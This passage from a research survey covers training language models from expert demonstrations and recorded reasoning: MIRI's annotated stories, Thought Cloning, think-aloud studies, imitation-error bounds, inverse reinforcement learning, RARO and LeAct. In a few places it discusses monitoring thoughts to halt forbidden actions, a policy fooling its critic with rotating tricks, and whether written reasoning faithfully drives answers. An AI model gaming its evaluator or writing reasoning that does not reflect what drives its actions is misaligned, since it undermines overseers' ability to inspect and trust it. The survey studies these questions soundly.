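Each story was to have about 1,000 steps, with about 50 words of story and an average of 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write one story and that the full dataset would take 20 author-years. It had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021, but the work was too slow, so it made the project public.

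As far as MIRI's notices show, the project never produced the large finished dataset that the experiment was meant to start from. MIRI posted a successful partial story in January 2022, and some writers had begun full-length ones by the end of that year. In March 2023 it replaced the prizes with a payment of $10 per step, about half the original prize's rate for a 1,000-step story. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project on May 31, 2024, according to its original announcement. Another MIRI page gives the closure date as May 31, 2023, but that is very probably wrong because MIRI was still recruiting then. Neither notice includes a reason for the closure or a count of completed stories. The project is evidence that detailed records of thought are slow to produce, but it leaves open whether a model could have learned from them.

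### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, did run a training experiment, with an agent that moves around a simulated maze. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy a demonstrator's actions. Thought Cloning also trains it to copy the demonstrator's thoughts, and to choose each action in light of the current thought. The loss has one part for each:

$$\min_{\theta_u,\theta_l}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\alpha\log \pi_{\theta_u}(th_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1})\;-\;\log \pi_{\theta_l}(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_t)\Big]$$

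Here $m$ is the agent's mission, such as an instruction to pick up a purple box. At step $t$, the agent sees $o_t$, and the demonstrator has the thought $th_t$ and takes the action $a_t$. The first part falls when the thought-writing network, with weights $\theta_u$, gives the demonstrator's thought a higher probability. The second part falls when a separate network, with weights $\theta_l$, gives the demonstrator's action a higher probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the thoughts count, and Hu and Clune gave them twice the weight of the actions.

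Thought Cloning learned much faster than behaviour cloning and ended with a higher success rate. Its advantage grew in mazes harder than those in training. Because Thought Cloning also uses a larger network, Hu and Clune trained nearly the same network without the part of the loss for imitating thoughts. That version did substantially worse, which suggests the gain came from the content of the thoughts. They also tested the benefit of inspecting thoughts by halting the agent whenever its thoughts included a forbidden action, such as touching a red object. This prevented almost all the forbidden behaviour.

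The thoughts in the training data came from a program, although the paper's subtitle refers to imitating human thinking. The program comes with the maze environment and solves every maze using hand-written rules. Hu and Clune translated its internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore" to produce a million demonstrations. Apart from some random noise, which they added to make the data more realistic, these sentences exactly recorded what produced the program's actions. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can gain from imitation under nearly ideal conditions, which recordings of people may not meet.

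### What people's recorded reasoning looks like

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and compared them with reasoning traces that 15 language models wrote for the same problems. The participants came from the recruitment site Prolific, and the problems needed no expertise. About 38% of the recordings reached a correct answer.

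One problem was to explain why a friend who is warm in person takes a day or two to answer text messages. In the paper's example, a person and a model reached the same diagnosis, but the person reasoned from their own feelings, while the model worked through the situation step by step as an outside observer. Across all the problems, people more often considered their circumstances and the limits of their own knowledge. The models' traces contained more of nearly everything else that Li and colleagues looked for, above all explicit ordering of steps.

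On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of people's reasoning averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, whereas model traces remained highly coherent even when they were incorrect. Readers can therefore often use incoherence to spot a person's mistakes, but can't rely on it to spot a model's.

Recordings of people thinking aloud can be very fragmentary. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks by ten students working on chemistry problems, some as short as "Two atoms". When they asked GPT-4.1 to continue as a novice student would, it often wrote out a complete or nearly complete solution. They suspect this is because models have learned from polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and partial understanding. If so, recordings could supply what existing training text mostly lacks. Expert recordings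 would probably be tidier than these, since earlier research found that experts' spoken reasoning is more coherent and more explicit about strategy.

### What AI companies buy from experts

AI companies now spend heavily on professional expertise. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

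Much of this money pays for things like rubrics and grades rather than recorded reasoning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the people who do this work, describes a former content marketer it calls Katya. On her first Mercor project, she and several hundred others invented questions for a chatbot, wrote ideal answers, and then listed in detail what made an answer ideal. On her second, she rated real conversations for tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. The criteria are rubrics and the ratings are grades. Only the ideal answers are demonstrations, and these needn't include the reasoning behind them, as the stop-smoking letters showed.

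凤凰网 reports that the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write criteria, because most work has no automatic test of quality like those for code. No comparable figure is public for recorded reasoning, and the buyers are secretive. Katya's managers called the customer only "the client". Purchases may also understate the influence of human reasoning, because models now write much of the training data. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, someone who trains models writes that this synthetic data still originates in human work.

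### Whether the expert is good at the task

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever steps the demonstrator takes, mistaken or sound, so the demonstrator has to be worth copying. Credentials alone don't show who is worth copying, because qualified experts can disagree. Reiter and colleagues recruited five experts to write letters to the same smokers, and the letters differed so much that the team could not find one consistent set of rules behind them. A model trained on all the letters would give some probability to each expert's approach and might combine incompatible ones.

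Experts who disagree in writing may still be able to agree on a common method. When three of the five discussed specific questions, such as whether a letter should admit that smoking has benefits, they agreed every time, usually quickly. Developers could therefore have experts agree on a method before recording their reasoning. Where a problem has a known answer, developers can also discard recordings that end in a wrong answer, although bad reasoning can still lead to a correct one.

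Another difficulty is that models have caught up with many of the available experts. Physicians rated Buckley and colleagues' AI system above an expert, so training it to imitate that expert could make it worse in the respects the physicians valued. Recordings of expert reasoning are more promising for tasks on which models still do worse than the best people.

### Whether the report matches the thinking

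In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and give plausible-sounding explanations instead. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. A model trained on the shoppers' explanations would learn to cite the stockings' knit or sheerness rather than their position.

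Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that the timing and type of report matter. People who explain a choice afterwards may have to reconstruct their reasons, while those who speak as they work can report the thoughts passing through their attention without explaining them. On this view, the stockings study discredits answers to "why did you choose that?" but not think-aloud recordings.

Later evidence mostly supports their view that speaking does not disturb thinking. Wurgaft and colleagues cite an analysis of 94 studies that found no sign that thinking aloud changes behaviour. In their own experiment, 640 people thought aloud while playing an arithmetic game and 60 played without being asked to speak. Those who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems and the others solved 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds per problem,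 but the same problems were hard for both groups.

These results don't show that a recording is complete. Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the game. People also tend not to voice steps they have performed many times, so the most skilled experts, whose methods are most worth copying, may leave out the most. The stop-smoking expert worked out what cigarettes cost his patient in a year but gave no figures for her health risks, and he didn't say why, even in his recording.

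How closely a doctor's written reasoning needs to match their actual thinking depends on the model's purpose. A model that only needs to reach good answers can learn from any text that leads reliably from the case to the diagnosis, even if the doctor reached it differently. If people want to inspect the model's reasoning, its answers also have to depend on the steps it writes, and training on an accurate record of the doctor's thoughts can't guarantee that.

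### Whether the model has the knowledge the expert used

A doctor who says "this rash doesn't look like spotted fever" is drawing on years of seeing rashes and on seeing this patient. The transcript contains her conclusion but not her experience or what she saw. Training pushes the model to write such sentences even if it lacks the knowledge behind them, so it may learn to make claims about rashes that it has no basis for. Developers can supply some of what is missing, such as a photograph or test results, but they often can't tell what a particular model knows.

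Even MIRI thought that GPT-3 might be wholly unable to use the annotated stories, and that a later model might succeed with the same data. Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a model's capability matters in this way. They identified the order of steps typical of successful reasoning on each type of problem, then instructed models to follow it. On problems with unclear goals or several possible solutions, this raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of weaker models. The models were instructed rather than trained, but the result suggests that a good method helps only a model that can carry out its steps. Experiments that train models on human-written reasoning provide more direct evidence.

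### Whether the model stays near the recorded situations

Suppose a model imitating an expert's recorded reasoning has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Its chance of completing 100 steps without one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A mistake can also lead to more, because the recording covers only the situations the expert reached, and the mistake may put the model in a different one.

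In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage. Let $C(\pi)$ be the average total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs at most 1. If the imitator $\hat\pi$ errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations that the expert $\pi^*$ reaches, then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ appears because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, an imitator that always recovered immediately would lose 0.1 on average, but the bound allows a loss of 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. The usual remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, which requires the expert's time throughout training.

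Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra replied in 2024 that this picture is too pessimistic for behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. Ross and Bagnell's bound treats $\epsilon$ as fixed. But the log losses of all the steps add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, so training that fits whole sequences well limits the chance of leaving the expert's path at any point. If the total cost of the task is at most $R$ and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with $n$ demonstrations

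$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \lesssim \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model could learn, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. The length $T$ no longer appears. If the only cost is 1 for a wrong diagnosis, then $R = 1$, and the guarantee is the same for 10 steps of reasoning as for 1,000. Longer demonstrations contain more examples of single steps, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

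This result assumes that the model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, $\log|\Pi|$ can itself grow with the length of the task. Experts whose choices vary require more demonstrations for the same accuracy. The model must also be able to learn the expert's policy, which depends partly on having the expert's knowledge. It can't learn the policy if, for example, the doctor relied on a rash it can't see. For a large network, $\log|\Pi|$ may also be so large that the formula is of little use in practice.

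Hu and Clune ran into the problem in an early version of their agent. During training, the agent always chose its actions using the demonstrator's perfect thoughts, so it never practised recovering from a mistaken one. In tests it had to use its own thoughts, and it often alternated between wrong plans without trying anything new. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts during training produced too much nonsense, but gradually replacing the demonstrator's thoughts with the agent's worked well.

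Recordings of real people contain some wrong turns and recoveries, which polished solutions leave out, though they may not contain many. In the recordings that Li and colleagues collected, backtracking (returning to an earlier step to correct it) averaged only 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 2.

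## The case for inferring the goal or the reasoning from what experts do

Detailed records of thought are slow to produce, as MIRI found, but experts produce finished work every day. Doctors record diagnoses, poets publish poems and programmers answer questions online, mostly without recording their reasoning. Some experts can't record it. For example, a poker solver, a program that calculates near-optimal play, outputs only how often to fold, call or raise in each situation.

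Supporters of inference argue that training should recover what these records leave out. Developers can infer the goal, as a reward on which the expert's behaviour would score well, and train a model to pursue it. Or they can infer the reasoning by searching for traces that lead to the expert's answer. A model that has learned the goal might pursue it in situations no expert has demonstrated. The model also writes its own traces, so it can build on knowledge it already has instead of copying remarks that rest on a doctor's experience.

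### Why the direct objective is intractable

The natural objective is to make the expert's answer as probable as possible, whatever reasoning the model writes first. For a question $q$, an expert answer $a$ and a reasoning trace $z$, that probability is

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid q, z)$$

Suppose a model could write only two traces about the Still's disease patient. 10% of the time, it writes one that considers the timing of the rash, and then names Still's disease with 80% probability. The other 90% of the time, it writes one that ignores the rash, and then names Still's disease with 5% probability. Its total probability of naming Still's disease is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.125$. Training could raise this probability by making the first trace more common.

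A real model can write far more than two traces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible traces of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but there are still too many sensible ones to list. Sampling a few traces gives an estimate of the sum, but a poor one when success is rare. If one trace in 10,000 leads to the expert's answer, a sample of 16 will almost always contain no such trace.

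### Rewards from the probability of the expert's answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) avoids computing the full sum by scoring one trace at a time. The model writes a trace, and the reward is the probability that the model would give the expert's answer next. In the example above, the two traces earn 0.8 and 0.05. The average reward over the model's traces equals the full sum, so reinforcement learning on this reward increases that sum.

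Rewarding a model with the probability it assigns to the expert's answer is, on average, the same as sampling an answer and giving a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's exactly, as *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Using the probability removes the randomness of which answer the model samples. But a model that starts with almost no chance of producing the expert's answer learns almost nothing. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability can help, because a rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million then counts as much as a rise from 1% to 10%.

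Multiplying token probabilities also gives long answers very low scores. If a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of 35%. If the expert used one unexpected synonym that the model gives 1%, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.4%. *RLPR* (2025) therefore averages the token probabilities instead, so the synonym lowers the reward only from 0.90 to 0.81. However, the reward would fall by the same small amount if the unlikely token were the name of the disease.

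*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) lets the model finish its own answer, then measures the probability of the expert's answer given the model's. An equivalent answer in different words should make the expert's more probable and so earn partial credit. *DARL* (2026) adapts this family of rewards to encourage more varied answers. All these methods compare the model's work with one recorded answer, which is a poor standard for tasks such as poetry, because a good poem about a father leaving may not make the words of another good poem on the subject more likely.

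### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Ng and Russell found that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, a basic difficulty they called degeneracy. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. They therefore chose a reward that fits the expert's behaviour and makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the aim is a reward that clearly separates desired policies from undesired ones.

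Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as a driver's speed, distance from other cars and time spent off the road. If $\mu(\pi)$ is the average total of each feature under policy $\pi$, and $w$ is the unknown set of weights, then the policy's average return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. A learner whose average feature totals match the expert's therefore gets the same average return as the expert, whatever $w$ is.

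Later methods usually assume that the expert is noisily rational, meaning that the expert chooses each course of action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better actions are then more likely, but the expert still makes mistakes. This assumption also usually rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because under that reward the expert would act at random.

These methods required a lot of computation because testing each guess at the reward meant running reinforcement learning on it, seeing what behaviour resulted, then adjusting the guess and starting again. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that finding a reward and then optimising it amounts to finding a policy that visits the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the expert does, up to a correction that depends on how the reward is restricted. Researchers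 can therefore train the policy to match those frequencies directly, without first finding a reward.

Exact matching doesn't work with a limited number of demonstrations, because most combinations of situation and action never appear in them. Ho and Ermon instead set up a game between two networks. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the game's objective at equilibrium is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's behaviour and the learner's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two match. In simulated physical control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method beat its competitors by a wide margin.

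They expected the method to avoid compounding errors because it evaluates whole courses of action. A later result by Foster, Block and Misra weakens this argument against supervised fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives another reason to learn a reward, which is that the policy can depart from the demonstrations in ways that still serve the intent behind them.

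### RARO

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) applied this kind of game to language models that reason before they answer. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), needs only questions and expert answers. Many of these exist, and they give the example of highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Cai and colleagues begin with the intractable sum. The exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty expresses the total probability of an answer through its reward, without mentioning traces. They substitute this into the log probability of the expert answers and differentiate with respect to $\phi$, the parameters of the reward:

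$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big)$$

The first term raises the reward for the expert's answers, and the second lowers it for the model's own. Both are averages over answers, so they can be estimated by sampling instead of summing over traces. Strictly, the second average should use the best policy for the current reward, but RARO uses the current policy.

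One round of training has four steps:

1. The policy reads a question and writes 16 outputs, each with a trace and an answer.
2. A critic reads the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, without labels or the policy's trace. It reasons in writing, then picks the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic earns 1 for finding the expert's answer and about 0.55 for a tie.
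4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles at once, since a single language model plays them both.

If the critic picks the expert 60% of the time, declares a tie 20% of the time and picks the policy 20% of the time, the policy's average reward is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.32$. The critic's is $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.71$.

The tie option matters most once the policy is good. A critic that can't tell two answers apart earns 0.5 on average by guessing, and it earns more by declaring a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. The policy then gets a steady reward of 0.6 for matching the expert, instead of one that depends on a random guess. In the experiments, the critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time.

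RARO also keeps the policy's past answers in a replay buffer and draws half of the critic's examples from it. Without the buffer, the policy could fool the critic with one trick, switch to another when the critic learned to detect the first, and return to the first once the critic had forgotten it.

The derivation above applies to a critic that judges one answer at a time. Cai and colleagues tried that version, but its rewards were too erratic, so they switched to comparing pairs. The evidence for the final design is therefore mainly experimental. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with full RARO scored 41.3% on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% without the paired comparison, 35.9% without the critic's written reasoning and 35.4% without the replay buffer. Supervised fine-tuning scored 35.7%, so removing either the written reasoning or the replay buffer eliminated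 essentially all of RARO's advantage.

### What RARO achieved

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry, using Qwen2.5 models with no special training in reasoning. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each.

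| Training | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B model | DeepMath accuracy, 7B model | Poetry win rate against the published poem, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT on expert answers with explanations by the starting model | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
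| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic check (RLVR) | 57.7% | 66.2% | No check exists |

On Countdown, RARO scored within a few points of training with an answer checker. Given the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, a RARO model tried nineteen expressions that failed, some more than once, before it reached $48/(19-(11+6))$. This kind of search needs many tokens. RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096, while SFT scored 40.7% whatever the limit.

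Countdown was also a favourable test. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers, and Cai and colleagues discarded every puzzle it couldn't solve, so the expert was never wrong. The critic could verify an expression with simple arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again, RARO recovered about 60% of the gain that a real check provided. SFT on the expert answers slightly lowered accuracy on DeepMath, although the difference is within the margin of error.

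The poetry result is the most relevant to tasks whose answers can't be checked, and the hardest to interpret. For 256 prompts, GPT-5 compared each model's poem with the published one. It picked RARO's poem over the published one a quarter of the time, about four times as often as it picked SFT's. Human readers might judge differently. Training was also less stable than on the other tasks, and the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated.

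For the iterative DPO baseline, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled one answer per question from the model, paired it with the expert's, and always marked the expert's as the winner. No human compared the answers, so the baseline does not test human preference feedback. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.2% after the third, and Cai and colleagues reported the best round. The drop may be because many puzzles have several solutions, and these pairs train the model against its own correct expression whenever it differs from the expert's. RARO's critic, by contrast, can label such a pair a tie.

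The probability-based reward was the best of the other methods on DeepMath, but it barely improved on the starting model on Countdown or poetry. Cai and colleagues suspect that on Countdown the small model's probabilities contained too little information to guide training. The weak result on poetry fits the objection that one recorded poem is a poor standard for judging another.

RARO took 15% longer per training step than RLVR on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and it needed more steps because the critic had to learn its task first. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) develops a related method that also uses only expert answers. A judge assigns a continuous probability that serves as the policy's reward, so an answer that nearly passes as a reference gets a higher reward than one that obviously doesn't.

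Another limitation is that the critic is rewarded for finding the expert's answer even when the policy's is better. If the policy started to write clearer proofs than the expert's, the critic could use that clarity to tell them apart. RARO is therefore best suited to reaching an expert's level rather than surpassing it. It also doesn't produce a statement of the expert's goal that people could read and correct. Cai and colleagues report that the critic writes detailed justifications, but that it is hard to extract a stable set of criteria from them, and that the critic may favor very different answers at different points in training.

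### A reward for each token of reasoning

RARO's critic ignores the reasoning and judges only the answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use expert reasoning traces where they exist, but learn a reward from them instead of imitating them. Their critic reads a trace and gives each token $y_t$ a probability $D_\phi(y_t)$ that it belongs to good reasoning. The token's reward is

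$$v_\phi(y_t) = \log D_\phi(y_t) - \log\big(1 - D_\phi(y_t)\big)$$

A token with a probability of 90% earns about 2.2, one at 50% earns nothing, and one at 20% loses about 1.4.

A critic trained only to separate the expert's traces from the model's might learn to recognise the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also count a model's trace as good if it ends in the same answer as the expert's. They also take expert traces, insert errors such as a changed number or a flipped plus sign, and count the results as bad. With a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, counting traces with matching answers as good raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. The method needs no separate checking program, but much of its signal comes from comparing the final answer with the expert's.

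Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, covering school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of academic subjects. Their method beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, counting its best version for each. Training with a reward from an external check beat their method in all nine. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, SFT scored 70.1%, their method 85.8% and the external check 89.0%.

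Detailed feedback did not usually help training. Scoring only the last token and applying that score to the whole trace worked best in seven of the nine combinations. When the critic scored every token, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics fell to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes, which add up when it judges every token.

The learned reward can also help choose among finished answers. Using it to pick the best of 16 samples raised accuracy in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points. The largest gain only raised the failed model from 38.4% to 55.7%, so the smaller improvements to good models are more informative.

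Token-level rewards were more useful for finding errors. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct traces and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For Llama 3.1 8B, this drop came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The critic was trained on the same kinds of errors, so it may do worse on subtler mistakes. *rePIRL* (2026) likewise uses inverse reinforcement learning to derive rewards for intermediate steps from expert traces.

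### LeAct

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, try to recover the reasoning itself, for experts that leave only actions. They show a language model a situation $x$ and the expert's action $y$, and ask it to explain why the action is right. Models readily produce explanations that sound plausible but have no connection to the action, so Yang and colleagues test whether each one helps. An explanation $z$ gets the score

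$$\Delta(z) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model chooses the expert's action after reading the explanation. The denominator is the probability that it does so after reasoning unaided, which Yang and colleagues estimate from four attempts. If an explanation raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, it scores $\log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92$ and LeAct can keep it. If the probability falls to 0.15, the score is $-0.29$ and LeAct drops the explanation.

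In each round, the model writes eight explanations per situation, and LeAct keeps at most the two with the highest positive scores. It then fine-tunes the model to write those explanations, followed by the expert's action, given only the situation. The model also practises explaining known actions, so the explanations it writes in the next round should be better. Poker solvers often mix actions, for example by folding 38% of the time, and a model could copy such numbers into its explanation. The prompt therefore gives only a rough summary, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls".

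The score comes from the same sum over traces that RARO avoids. In the full derivation, the weight of each explanation includes a second factor, $p_\theta(z \mid x)/q(z \mid x, y)$. This is the probability that the model writes the explanation unaided, divided by the probability that it writes it when it already knows the action. Yang and colleagues omit this factor because it is difficult to compute. LeAct can therefore favour explanations that make sense only once the action is known.

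They tested LeAct with Qwen3-8B on poker, the bluffing game Liar's Dice, and a simulated robot that stacks cubes. They compared it with direct imitation of the expert's actions, without any reasoning, and with expert iteration, in which the model reasons without seeing the expert's action and then trains on its most successful attempts. The table gives results in situations that were not in the training data. The poker results are the KL divergence from the solver's strategy, so lower is better, and the robot results are the share of cubes in the right place.

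| Training | Simplified poker with unseen card ranks | Flop Hold'em, a much larger poker game | Cube stacking, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 2.462 | 0.0321 | 48.2% |
| Direct imitation | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 39.8% |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 43.6% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 57.8% |

In Flop Hold'em, LeAct also beat direct imitation by 6 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.3. It beat expert iteration by 6.2, but with a standard error of 2.8, which is weaker evidence. On the unseen card ranks, LeAct was about three times closer to the solver than the alternatives, but still far worse than on ranks it had trained on. In the smallest poker game, direct imitation was good enough because the model could memorise the whole strategy.

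LeAct's advantage depends on both selecting good explanations and having the solver's exact probabilities. Choosing explanations by their scores worked better than choosing them at random. But when Yang and colleagues trained on the model's own action after each explanation instead of the solver's probabilities, the amount that a perfect opponent could win rose from 0.16 to 1.06, worse than the 0.44 that standard expert iteration allowed.

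The robotics result is evidence for a somewhat different method. The "experts" were successful attempts by leading language models, which supply one action at a time and no probabilities, so Yang and colleagues replaced the score with a simpler measure of whether the action matched the expert's. LeAct placed more cubes than the other methods on 20 tasks that none of those leading models had fully solved. On the easier tasks, its typical attempt was worse than those of the other three methods, and it led only when each method was judged by the best of many attempts.

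Yang and colleagues still had to start LeAct with examples of written reasoning from a more capable language model, because Qwen3-8B could not explain these games well enough at first. The explanations that pass LeAct's filter are better supported than those in Cai and colleagues' baseline, in which a small model explained the expert answers and trained on everything it wrote. That baseline fell far below ordinary SFT on Countdown, though it did better on DeepMath.

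### When the expert makes mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and the noisily rational model allows only for random mistakes. Real experts also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a doctor orders an unnecessary scan for 80% of patients with headaches. Under the noisily rational model, her reward for ordering the scan must be $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ higher than for not ordering it. More records of this habit would only strengthen that conclusion, and a model trained on the inferred reward might order the scan for nearly everyone.

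Records from several experts can help if their mistakes differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a method for learning from a mixture of imperfect demonstrators and tests it on a language model that must choose the right tools for arithmetic. It also warns that a learned reward can inherit biases and systematic errors from the demonstrations. Comparing the doctors won't reveal the mistake if they all learned to order the scan at the same medical school.

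### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer an expert's goal and weaknesses together. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and for any reward, some planner produces exactly that policy.

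Consider a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for colds. She may want her patients to recover and be wrong about antibiotics. She may want to please patients who expect a prescription, and be good at it. She may have no goal and prescribe from habit. She may even want her patients to stay ill, but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve that aim. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits every prescription she writes. In general, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

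$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the opposite goal with the opposite planner always produces the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more demonstrations can't help. The stakes are also high. Whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward compatible with the evidence under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

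When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. "She prescribes from habit" requires little more than a description of what the doctor does, so it is close to the simplest explanation. The reversed goal is about as simple as the true one. A sensible explanation also has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include facts like these.

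Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are simple when simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. They argue only informally that the sensible explanations are more complex, and they label that claim a conjecture. The proof that the reversed goal can't be ruled out doesn't depend on this conjecture.

If developers only want a model to do what the expert does, they needn't separate the expert's goals from the expert's errors, since every explanation predicts the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, Ho and Ermon's matching of frequencies, and RARO all have this modest aim. Developers do need to separate goals from errors when the model is supposed to do better than the expert, or to act well where the expert's habits no longer apply, and these are among the main reasons to infer a goal. For example, whether a model should stop prescribing antibiotics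 for colds depends on whether the expert prescribed them by mistake, which developers can't tell from the prescriptions alone.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes, often with some agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer someone's goals. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about mistakes and motives, so it may already have absorbed many of these assumptions. RARO's critic, for instance, starts as a model that can recognise an arithmetic error before it is trained on any expert answers. Demonstrations alone can't show whether such a model's assumptions are the right ones.

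### Whether the recovered reasoning is the expert's

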